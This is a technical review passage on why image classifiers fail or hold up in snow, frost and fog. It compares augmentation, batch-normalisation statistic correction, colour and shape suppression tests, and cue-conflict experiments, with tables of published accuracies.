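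One study trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine common alterations, five that move or distort the picture and four that change its colours. Combinations that produced images closer to those of a given corruption generally gave lower error on that corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The relationship was clear for frost, among others, but not for brightness, possibly because ordinary photographs already vary so much in brightness that a single average describes the change badly.

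If augmentation works through resemblance, its benefits should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ten new corruptions that were far from the ImageNet-C ones in their feature space but about as hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. These are the error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
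| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions, and training with patches of noise gained almost nothing. The result for repainted photographs is relevant to the explanation from spatial structure, because training on them strengthens a network's preference for shape but lost two-thirds of its benefit on the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suspect that repainting mostly helps against fine, repeated patterns, which are less common in their new set.

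AutoAugment, a learned mixture of alterations tuned for accuracy on clean images, has some of the best results in weather. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast steps, because both are benchmark corruptions, and trained the same kinds of network as before. They did not test frost. The accuracies are averages over the five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training | AutoAugment |
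|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 85.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 90.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-C, fog | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 69.8% | 74.1% |

AutoAugment nearly halves the error in fog on CIFAR-10-C. It also raises accuracy under contrast changes from 82.3% to 95.3%, which suggests that some of the remaining steps alter contrast too. That would fit the idea that networks do well in fog when they were trained on faint, pale pictures. But the minimal sample distance doesn't predict AutoAugment's accuracy in fog well, so the size of this gain is still partly unexplained.

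Another experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They trained networks on almost all the other corruptions, including brightness and contrast, and tested them in fog. Accuracy was 90.6%, barely above the ordinary network's 90.0%. But the mixture also contained noise, and training on noise alone lowers accuracy in fog to 71.9%, so the harm from noise may have cancelled out the benefit of training on contrast.

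The resemblance explanation would be doubtful if purely geometric changes to training images helped in weather as much as changes to brightness and colour. Qiu and colleagues' AugMix networks partly test this. Brightness and colour changes helped more than geometric ones when the test images had frost or altered brightness, but not when they had fog, so resemblance seems to explain the results for frost and brightness better than those for fog.

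### The average and spread of a network's signals

Weather might also make a network misread signals that are still usable. The layers that rescale signals inside the WideResNet-28-10 are called batch normalisation layers, and many other CNNs contain them too. For each channel (the output of one filter across the picture), the layer subtracts an average μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

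It then applies a learned scale and shift. Both μ and σ come from the training pictures, so they may be wrong for pictures taken in fog.

Suppose a channel that responds to edges had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in training. On a clear day, a fox's outline produces a signal of 1.0, which the layer turns into (1.0 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2, a strong response. Now suppose an even fog shrinks every signal in the channel to 40% of its strength. The outline produces 0.4, which the layer turns into (0.4 − 0.5)/0.25 = −0.4, a below-average response. If the layer instead uses the channel's average and standard deviation in fog, which are 0.2 and 0.1, the outline gives (0.4 − 0.2)/0.1 = 2, the same as on a clear day.

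Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, make this correction by measuring the statistics again on the corrupted images. If s marks the statistics from training, t those from n test images and w the weight given to the test images, the new values are

$$\bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}$$

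N sets how much weight the old statistics keep. With N = 0, the layer uses only the test images.

The table shows how this affected a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy recovered, calculated from a clean error of 23.9%.

| Corruptions | Error before | Error after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 33% |
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 30% |
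| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 22% |
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 42% |

About a third of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses in weather therefore comes from outdated statistics. The other two-thirds may come from features that the weather has damaged or hidden, or from changes that a new average and spread can't correct. The correction also narrows the gap between weather and noise only from 19 points to 15, although it removed almost two-thirds of the gap on CIFAR-10-C.

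On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, re-estimating the statistics of the WideResNet-28-10 removed 58% of its errors in frost, 41% in fog and 31% in snow, but only 10% under brightness changes, where it made few errors to begin with. Frost caused more errors than any other weather before the correction and about as many as snow afterwards. Much of frost's effect was therefore a change in the average and spread of the network's signals, which is surprising because the frost filter adds sharp cracks to the picture.

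Later work confirms that most of the benefit of adaptation comes from the new statistics. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) ran several adaptation methods but kept the training statistics, and the methods lost their advantage even though they could still adjust the scale and shift in each layer. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that new statistics make networks much more robust.

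The correction works best with many images that share the same problem. Schneider and colleagues found that using a single corrupted image could lower ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4% if the old statistics kept most of the weight, only a little over a third of the improvement from a large batch. In *TTN* (2023), a WideResNet-40 with a related method had errors of 10.3% in snow, 9.9% in frost and 11.3% in fog with 200 images at a time, but 14.7%, 14.6% and 17.3% with single images. The single-image errors are close to the unadjusted errors of a WideResNet-40-2 in *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (2022), although the two papers may not have used the same trained network. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the ImageNet-C corruptions together, new statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1%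 to 60.9%. A camera in a snowstorm would be a favourable case, because all its pictures share the same weather.

Batch normalisation isn't the root cause, though. Schneider and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 without it, which had mean corruption errors of about 72%, compared with 76.7% for the usual version before correction and 62.2% after. Weather presumably shifts the signals in those networks too, but they have no stored averages to replace. Vision transformers usually calculate new averages for each patch, and ViT-base still mislabels half the images in heavy snow.

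Accuracy would barely recover if weather had destroyed the features a network uses. Schneider and colleagues conclude from the gains that those features are still present in the corrupted images, but they don't establish which features these are. Fog shrinks differences in colour and brightness by the same factor, so new statistics would restore a channel that responds to orange fur just as they restore one that responds to edges.

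### Which explanations can be true together

Training on web pictures and training on altered pictures both expose a network to images that resemble weather. Part of the benefit may simply be that the network gets better statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. New statistics lowered its mean corruption error only from 51.7% to 51.6%, but lowered that of the same network trained on ImageNet alone from 66.6% to 56.7%. They suggest that the larger collection had already removed the shift that new statistics correct.

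Some kinds of training do more than fix the statistics. These are mean corruption errors for ResNet-50s, and each lead is over the ordinary network:

| Training | Error before new statistics | Lead | Error after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | – | 62.2% | – |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 69.3% | 7.4 | 59.5% | 2.7 |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 11.4 | 51.0% | 11.2 |

AugMix keeps nearly all its lead, so it must improve the network in a way that new averages can't. Repainting loses almost two-thirds of its lead, so much of the robustness that Geirhos and colleagues attributed to shape may have come from statistics that suited corrupted images better.

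None of this rules out reliance on shape. A model could have learned from foggy web photographs to follow outlines, or to use the hue that survives in fog, and it could also tolerate low-frequency changes. The explanations can be tested with a distortion that leaves outlines clear but that the model has never seen. A model that withstands fog because it recognises outlines should handle the new distortion without further training, whereas one that depends on exposure should need to train on it first.

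Results on LAION-C hint that classifiers rely on outlines. Before any training on these distortions, the large vision transformer scored 88.2% on pictures overlaid with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, which leaves most edges in place. It scored 51.2% on pictures with bent vertical lines, which keep the colours but break up contours. But Li and colleagues did not match the two distortions for how much information they remove, so the lines may just be harder.

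Researchers could separate the effects of exposure and normalisation by running the proposed experiment with a weather-free LAION on a CNN with batch normalisation. If the retrained network did badly in fog, they could recompute its normalisation statistics from foggy images. If this restored its accuracy, the missing photographs would have mattered mainly because they set those statistics. If its accuracy stayed low, the network would have needed those photographs to learn features that work in fog.

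## Removing one cue at a time

Snow, frost and fog change colour, contrast and edges at once, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy in bad weather which of these it relied on. A suppression test weakens one cue and leaves the others as intact as possible. The less accuracy a model retains, the more it relied on that cue.

### Ways to weaken colour, shape or texture

Greyscale conversion sets all three channels of each pixel to its grey value, calculated as in the snow filter, so that the picture still fits the model's input. The orange fox pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes 0.50. Almost every edge survives, but edges between equally bright colours disappear. A grass pixel of (0.3, 0.65, 0.2) becomes 0.49, so an orange fox on that grass would lose its outline along with its colour.

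Channel shuffling randomly swaps the red, green and blue values across the whole picture. The fox pixel might become (0.2, 0.4, 0.8), which is blue, and its grey value would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. Hue rotation turns every hue by the same angle around the colour wheel and keeps the saturation.

Both methods replace the right colour with a wrong one, which can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) found that ordinary networks were more accurate on greyscale images than on wrongly coloured ones. The difference was small in a recent comparison by Kihara and colleagues, whose ordinary ResNet-34 scored 62.4% on greyscale ImageNet images and averaged about 60.5% over nine hue rotations, although some angles lowered accuracy much more than others.

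Patch shuffling, used by Mummadi and colleagues, disrupts shape by rearranging squares of the picture. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the outline of a fox but may leave its head whole, so Burgert and colleagues use it to suppress global shape. To suppress local shape, they use a 6-by-6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide and cut through the head as well. Patch rotation instead turns each square in place.

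Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, a ResNet-50 with basic training retained 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, retained 91% with the seams alone and 35% after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that false edges don't explain the whole loss, but these edges could explain about half of it for the ResNet-50.

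Grid distortion moves the points of a grid by random amounts and stretches the picture smoothly between them, which avoids cuts.

Gaussian blur reduces texture, such as fur, by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, but it also softens contours. A bilateral filter gives most weight to neighbours of similar colour, so strong edges stay sharp. Faint edges, such as the outline of a pale muzzle against snow, can still disappear.

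Burgert and colleagues measured these side effects on 800 ImageNet pictures. They scored texture by combining the variation within small windows with the share of high frequencies, and shape by combining two comparisons of the edges before and after the change. Jiang and colleagues used the same four measurements for greyscale and grid distortion.

| Operation | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
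| Greyscale | over 99% | over 99% |
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 100% | 29% |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 100% | 18% |
| Grid distortion | 81% | 12% |

Every operation that targets shape or texture also changes the other cue. Blur removes a third of the shape score, and grid distortion removes a fifth of the texture score. The 100% for the two patch methods overstates how well they preserve texture, because the texture scores are capped at 100% and so don't reflect the extra fine detail that the seams add. Greyscale looks almost perfect partly because Burgert and colleagues define the scores on greyscale versions of the pictures, where an edge between equally bright colours is already missing.

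### What people and models lose

Burgert and colleagues tested people and models on the same pictures. They picked 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday classes, such as dog, bird and airplane. Twenty people saw each picture in one of five versions: original, greyscale, bilateral-filtered, or shuffled on a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and the person then chose a class name from a list. Earlier experiments had used buttons with silhouettes, which might have encouraged people to rely on shape.

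The twelve models saw the same five versions. For each class, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels that belonged to it, and they counted an answer as correct only if the total was above 0.5. These are the accuracies that people and some of the models retained:

| | Greyscale | Texture smoothed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
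| People | 100% | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92% | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 95% | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| EfficientNet | 99% | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86% | 76% | 80% | 22% |
| ConvMixer | 89% | 82% | 92% | 44% |
| ViT | 98% | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 98% | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Removing local shape hurt people and all twelve models most, while greyscale hurt people and eleven of the models least. The exception, ConvMixer, lost slightly more from greyscale than from the coarse shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not on texture as Geirhos and colleagues had argued. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. Burgert and colleagues warn, though, that modern training includes alterations such as blanking out parts of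 a picture, which may prepare a network for shuffled squares in particular.

The 800 pictures make all the models look robust. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Such pictures probably contain several good cues, so a model can lose one and still answer correctly. The sixteen classes are also broad, so confusing two similar animals may not count as an error. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average only 62% of its accuracy per class with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted by shuffling. The order of the cues was fairly consistent across classes. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than greyscale did in 94% of them, and smoothing did so in 78%.

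They also suppressed two cues at once in networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on other photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. Alongside shape, colour could still help these networks distinguish two animals with similar outlines.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets, covering tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of them, but not on the X-rays, which are already greyscale. Disrupting shape usually reduced accuracy less than it did for everyday photographs. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, but also on colour.

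A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely heavily on colour when colour identifies the class. Low reliance on colour in everyday photographs depends on the photographs as much as on the network, so a test of an outdoor classifier should use the classes it will have to identify outdoors.

### Matching the damage

Comparing the loss from blur with the loss from shuffling is risky because the two changes may not be equally severe. Suppose a model loses 20% of its accuracy under a light blur and 40% under a severe distortion of shape. The larger loss doesn't show that the model relies more on shape, because a distortion only as severe as the blur might have reduced its accuracy by 5%.

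Scores for edges and fine detail don't solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues shifted a picture five pixels sideways, which left the object perfectly recognisable. The shape score still fell sharply, because the edges no longer lined up with their old positions. A fair comparison depends on how much harder the change makes it to tell the classes apart.

Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates this without using any of the models under test. It first turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its patterns at several scales, in each colour channel and in 21 regions. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 classes in the clean pictures. Each picture becomes a point z in a space of at most 15 dimensions, where pictures of the same class form a cluster.

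If μₖ is the centre of class k, nₖ its number of pictures and μ the centre of all the pictures, the spread between classes and the spread within them are

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

The ratio of the two measures how well the classes separate, and SDI is the share of that separation that the alteration removes:

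$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If J is 4 for the clean pictures and 3 for blurred ones, the blur has an SDI of 0.25. The space stays fixed, so the scores for blurred and distorted pictures are on the same scale.

Jiang and colleagues applied many strengths of Gaussian blur and grid distortion to a set of 800 pictures built the same way as Burgert and colleagues' set. They plotted each model's retained accuracy against SDI. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion, so on this measure they relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the order Burgert and colleagues found.

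Matching explains only part of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations. They replaced the bilateral filter with a Gaussian blur, which removes more texture and more shape, and replaced patch shuffling with a distortion that does not cut up the image. In a pilot test before any matching, with each operation at one fixed strength, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, retained 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Only EfficientNet lost more from distortion, retaining 75% under blur and 73% under distortion, and it too lost more from blur once the comparison used equal SDI.

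The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Blur smears the small contours of an eye or ear along with the surrounding fur. Grid distortion bends those contours but leaves many of them sharp. A network that relied on small contours would therefore do badly under both shuffling and blur but fairly well under distortion, which is roughly what the two studies found. It would count as relying on local shape in one study and on texture in the other.

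SDI measures damage only to a particular set of handcrafted features, and a network may use others. Jiang and colleagues also fit the space to the same 800 clean pictures that serve as the reference, using up to 512 numbers per picture. With so few pictures for that many numbers, some of the separation between clean classes is probably accidental, and a small alteration could destroy it without removing anything a classifier needs. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, which gives their result some support, but they state that their conclusion holds only for the operations, models and pictures they tested.

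### How much colour costs

Jiang and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues that greyscale does the least harm. In the pilot test, their five CNNs retained on average 91% of their accuracy in greyscale, 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. Their five vision transformers retained on average 96% in greyscale and 84% under both blur and distortion. Greyscale did the least harm to each of the ten models.

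But neither study matched the strength of greyscale to that of the other changes. Jiang and colleagues used it at one fixed strength and left it out of the comparison at equal SDI. If greyscale removes only a little of the information that separates the 16 classes, we should expect a small drop in performance even from a model that uses colour well. Colour's low rank therefore doesn't establish that models rely on it less than on other cues. A fairer test would calculate the SDI of greyscale and compare greyscale with a blur and a distortion weak enough to have the same SDI.

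A greyscale test measures only a model's reliance on visible colour, because the model can still represent an object's typical colour internally. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that this typical colour can be read from an encoder's internal signals when the picture is grey, even if the object in the original photograph had an unusual colour. Presumably the model recognises the object from other cues and then activates what it has learned about that object.

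The loss was usually modest in older studies too. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), which used 16 classes, greyscale lowered the accuracy of three networks by 4.8% on average and that of people by 1.9%. The loss is larger when there are many similar classes. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* found that networks trained from scratch on 200 species of birds did much worse in greyscale than networks trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs.

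In 2021, De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of colour changes on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the accuracies:

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7, extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78.3% | 86.8% |
| Saturation set to zero | 32.6% | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| Hue set to zero (red) | 35.6% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
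| Only the green channel kept | 4.6% | 44.4% | 79.1% |
| Only the blue channel kept | 0.9% | 18.6% | 63.2% |

When saturation was removed from the images, AlexNet retained 57% of its accuracy, ResNet 86% and the large EfficientNet 93%. EfficientNet was also trained on far more images, so the improvement could come from its size, data or training method.

Some of these changes affect brightness and contrast as well as colour. Setting the saturation to zero gives every pixel the value of its highest channel, so the orange fox pixel becomes a pale 0.8 instead of the 0.50 it gets from ordinary greyscale conversion. An orange coat then merges with a light grey rock. Keeping only the blue channel makes the same pixel almost black, so ResNet's 18.6% on blue pictures reflects lost brightness and contrast as well as wrong colour. The wrong colour did matter, since the networks labelled many blue pictures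 as jellyfish, other underwater things or night scenes, and many reddened ones as pomegranates or red wine.

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that converting an image to greyscale barely changes its embedding, the list of numbers CLIP computes from the image. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its grey copy averaged about 0.90, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' test, in which CLIP retained 98% of its accuracy, and with the small greyscale loss in the *VLM-RobustBench* results.

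### Networks that learn without colour

A network trained only on colour photographs may fail on grey ones for two reasons. It may need information that only colour provides, or it may be unfamiliar with grey pictures. Training a second network on greyscale images helps separate these explanations, because unfamiliarity with such images can't explain the second network's errors.

In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained and tested networks entirely in colour or entirely in greyscale. The simplest was a fully connected network, which has no filters that slide across the picture.

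| Network | CIFAR-10, colour | CIFAR-10, grey | CIFAR-100, colour | CIFAR-100, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 55.2% | 45.9% | 26.5% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 84.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 84.7% | 58.6% | 52.9% |

The ResNets do almost as well without colour on ten classes, but on 100 classes they lose five or six points. The fully connected network loses far more, probably because it is worse at extracting shape and texture. Zhouluo trained each network only once and reports its best test result, so small differences between the two ResNets mean little. However, the networks did worse in greyscale in all six comparisons.

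Network depth also matters in face recognition. *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) trained face recognition networks on either colour or greyscale pictures and tested them all on colour pictures. Training on greyscale gave clearly worse results for ResNet-18, but the gap nearly closed for ResNet-50 and shrank further in deeper networks.

Kihara and colleagues provide the most useful comparison on full ImageNet. They trained several ResNet-34s in different ways, including one that learned partly from the outputs of another network trained only on greyscale pictures. The table also gives each network's shape bias in a cue-conflict test.

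| Training | Shape preference | Colour accuracy | Greyscale accuracy | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 73.9% | 62.4% | 84% |
| Greyscale-trained teacher | 25% | 74.6% | 69.5% | 93% |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 43% | 72.2% | 62.5% | 87% |
| Adversarial | 57% | 66.0% | 49.5% | 75% |

The network with the greyscale-trained teacher scored 7 points higher on grey pictures than the ordinary one and no worse on colour pictures. More than half of the ordinary network's 11.5-point loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with grey pictures rather than from missing information. Burgert and colleagues' already small figures for reliance on colour may be too high for the same reason.

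The networks that preferred shape more did not need colour less. The adversarially trained network had the strongest preference for shape and lost the most accuracy in greyscale, while the one with the greyscale-trained teacher hardly preferred shape and lost the least. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine texture and so makes it more dependent on colour. Such a network should also do badly in fog, as adversarially trained networks do.

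The network they trained using event cameras relied less on colour than the ordinary network, but patch shuffling affected it more. In the versions trained for longer, it kept 53% of its accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. It was consistently more accurate than the ordinary network in fog on ImageNet-C, despite being 4 points less accurate on clean images. This is some of the better evidence that relying on spatial structure helps in fog. But the event-trained network also relied less on fine texture, which could explain the gain instead.

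### Testing colour under snow

All these tests weaken a cue in clear weather. A model that hardly relies on colour without snow may still rely on it when flakes hide part of the outline and the fur. To find out, we can measure accuracy on four versions of every test image: clean, grey, snowy, and both grey and snowy. We can then check whether removing colour lowers accuracy more in the snowy images than in the clean ones.

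It is best to add the snow first and then convert the snowy picture to greyscale, so that both versions have the same flakes and differ only in colour. Adding frost after the conversion would leave a bluish tint from the ice in a picture that should have no colour.

Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images, 84% on grey ones, 70% in snow and 50% on grey, snowy ones. Greyscale costs 6 points in clear weather and 20 points in snow. The difference between these costs is the interaction:

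$$I = (A_{\text{snow}} - A_{\text{grey snow}}) - (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{grey}}) = 20 - 6 = 14 \text{ points}$$

Points can exaggerate an interaction, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to show a loss. A model with 90% accuracy answers most pictures with something to spare, whereas one with 70% has many pictures on which any further damage will change the answer. Log odds partly correct for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction, they are

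$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| | Colour | Greyscale | Cost in points | Cost in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 84% | 6 | 2.20 − 1.66 = 0.54 |
| Snow | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 − 0.00 = 0.85 |

Removing colour still has a larger effect in snow than in clear weather when measured in log odds, but the drop is only about 1.6 times as large, compared with more than three times in percentage points. The two scales can also disagree about whether there is an interaction. If the model had scored 58% on the grey, snowy images, greyscale would have lowered accuracy by 12 points in snow, twice the drop in clear weather, but the drop in log odds would have been 0.52, about the same as in clear weather. It is safest to claim an interaction only when it appears on both scales.

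A positive interaction like the one in the example counts against the idea that the model withstands snow because it doesn't need colour. Snow weakens the fox's orange without removing it, and this model would be using what is left, perhaps more than usual because the flakes have damaged the other cues. If removing colour lowers performance by the same amount in snow as in clear weather, snow has not changed how much the model relies on colour.

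A negative interaction means that colour matters less in snow. Either the snow has made the colour too faint for the model to use, or the model has good enough cues without it. If greyscale barely lowers accuracy in snow, the model's remaining accuracy doesn't depend on hue, which is what the spatial-structure explanation predicts. The model could still be using texture or the pattern of light and dark. Checking this requires the same test with grid distortion instead of greyscale, with the distortion applied before the snow so that it doesn't bend the flakes.

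The accuracy lost to greyscale in snow matters as well as the interaction. A model that loses half a point from greyscale in clear weather and one point in snow has a positive interaction, but it hardly needs colour in either. Very heavy snow can also hide a model's reliance on colour. If accuracy is already down to 15% on ten classes, where guessing gives 10%, greyscale can lower it by only about 5 points more, however much the model relied on colour. It makes sense to test several severities and give most weight to those where the model still classifies a fair share of images correctly.

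*Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (2026) uses the same two-by-two arrangement in medicine, varying whether a heart trace is coloured and whether the text prompt mentions colour. Colouring the trace raised a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.126 when the prompt mentioned colour and by 0.127 when it didn't, so the benefit came from the picture alone.

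*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) comes close to a version of this test for fog, which also lowers contrast. It tested 88 networks on colour images, greyscale images, and greyscale images with contrast cut to 20%. Twelve networks fell below 50% accuracy on the low-contrast images, while the other 76 lost very little. It didn't test low-contrast colour images, so we can't tell whether losing colour reduces accuracy more when contrast is low.

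### Sample size and controls

An interaction compares four accuracies, so it needs more images than a simple greyscale test. If the errors on the four versions were independent, the standard error in points, with accuracies as fractions and n images, would be

$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the example, 800 images give a 95% margin of about ±5.7 points, which is enough to detect an interaction of 14 points. In log odds, the margin is ±0.36, which is too wide to detect the example's interaction of 0.31. Using all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would narrow the margins to ±1.6 points and ±0.10. The true margins are usually narrower, because the same picture appears in all four versions and an easy picture tends to be easy in each. The analyst can account for this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of pictures, always keeping the four versions of a picture together,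 and measuring how much the interaction varies. More images don't reduce chance differences between training runs, so the test should also cover several networks trained from different random starting points.

Even a clear interaction may have nothing to do with colour. Grey and snowy pictures are both unfamiliar to most networks, and a network might cope with either change but not both. One control is to replace greyscale with a mild blur that also lowers accuracy by 6 points in clear weather. If the blur lowers accuracy by about 20 points in snow, as greyscale did, the network is generally fragile in snow, and the greyscale result is not evidence of a special need for colour.

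Another control is a network trained only on greyscale images. Suppose it scores 88% on clean grey images and 68% on grey, snowy ones. Then the grey, snowy images contain almost enough information to match the original network's 70% in snow, and the original network's fall to 50% came mostly from a lack of training on grey images. If the greyscale-trained network instead scores about 50% on the grey, snowy images, colour probably provides information in snow that is hard to replace.

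A network trained on greyscale images shows what is possible without colour, but it is a different network and may have learned different cues. A network trained on a mixture of colour and grey copies is a useful addition because it has seen both and can still rely on colour. None of these networks should train on snow, because that would change the robustness we are trying to explain. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) found that training on corrupted images tended to make accuracy more even across test conditions but lowered it on clean images. Retrained networks can therefore start from a different clean accuracy, so the fair comparison is how much each network's accuracy drops when colour is removed.

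## Setting shape against colour in one image

Unlike suppression tests, cue-conflict tests show which cue determines the classifier's answer when two cues point to different classes. The best-known cue-conflict test, however, sets shape against texture rather than colour.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. They kept only pictures that four CNNs all classified correctly, so that each cue was recognisable before they mixed it with another.

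They then mixed the pictures by style transfer. A trained CNN processes a photograph of a cat and one of elephant skin. The method gradually adjusts a third image so that the CNN's responses to it match those to the cat, position by position, and the correlations between filters match those for the elephant skin. These correlations record which patterns occur together but not where, so the new image has the layout of the cat and the surface of the elephant.

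The result was 1,280 hybrids, five for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape preference is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

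| | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape preference score counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, which can leave out many answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020), a ResNet-50 gave the shape class for 11.7% of the hybrid images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape preference was therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, which excludes the other 40% of its answers.

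The low scores come more from training than from the design of CNNs. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on the hybrids, the networks learned to name the shape at least as easily as the texture. Ordinary ImageNet training uses random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture and often cut off an object's outline. With larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50's shape preference rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, though its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

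For our question, the main problem is that style transfer copies the colours of the elephant skin along with its wrinkles, so a network that labels the image "elephant" could be relying on either. Colour may play some part. When Hermann and colleagues added only colour distortion to the training, which makes colour a less reliable cue, texture classifications fell from 48.4% to 44.2% and shape classifications rose from 11.7% to 15.3%. A more direct test would be to turn the hybrids grey and count how many texture classifications remain.

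### Objections to the hybrids and the score

Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. CNNs add up local evidence from the whole picture, so the texture class gains an advantage just by covering more area. In a control experiment that supports this objection, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. The CNNs' preference for texture became weaker, though Geirhos and colleagues caution that shape and texture are harder to tell apart in those images.

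The silhouette buttons may nudge people towards shape here too. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and people still often chose the shape. But if those people used the same buttons, this result doesn't rule out such a nudge.

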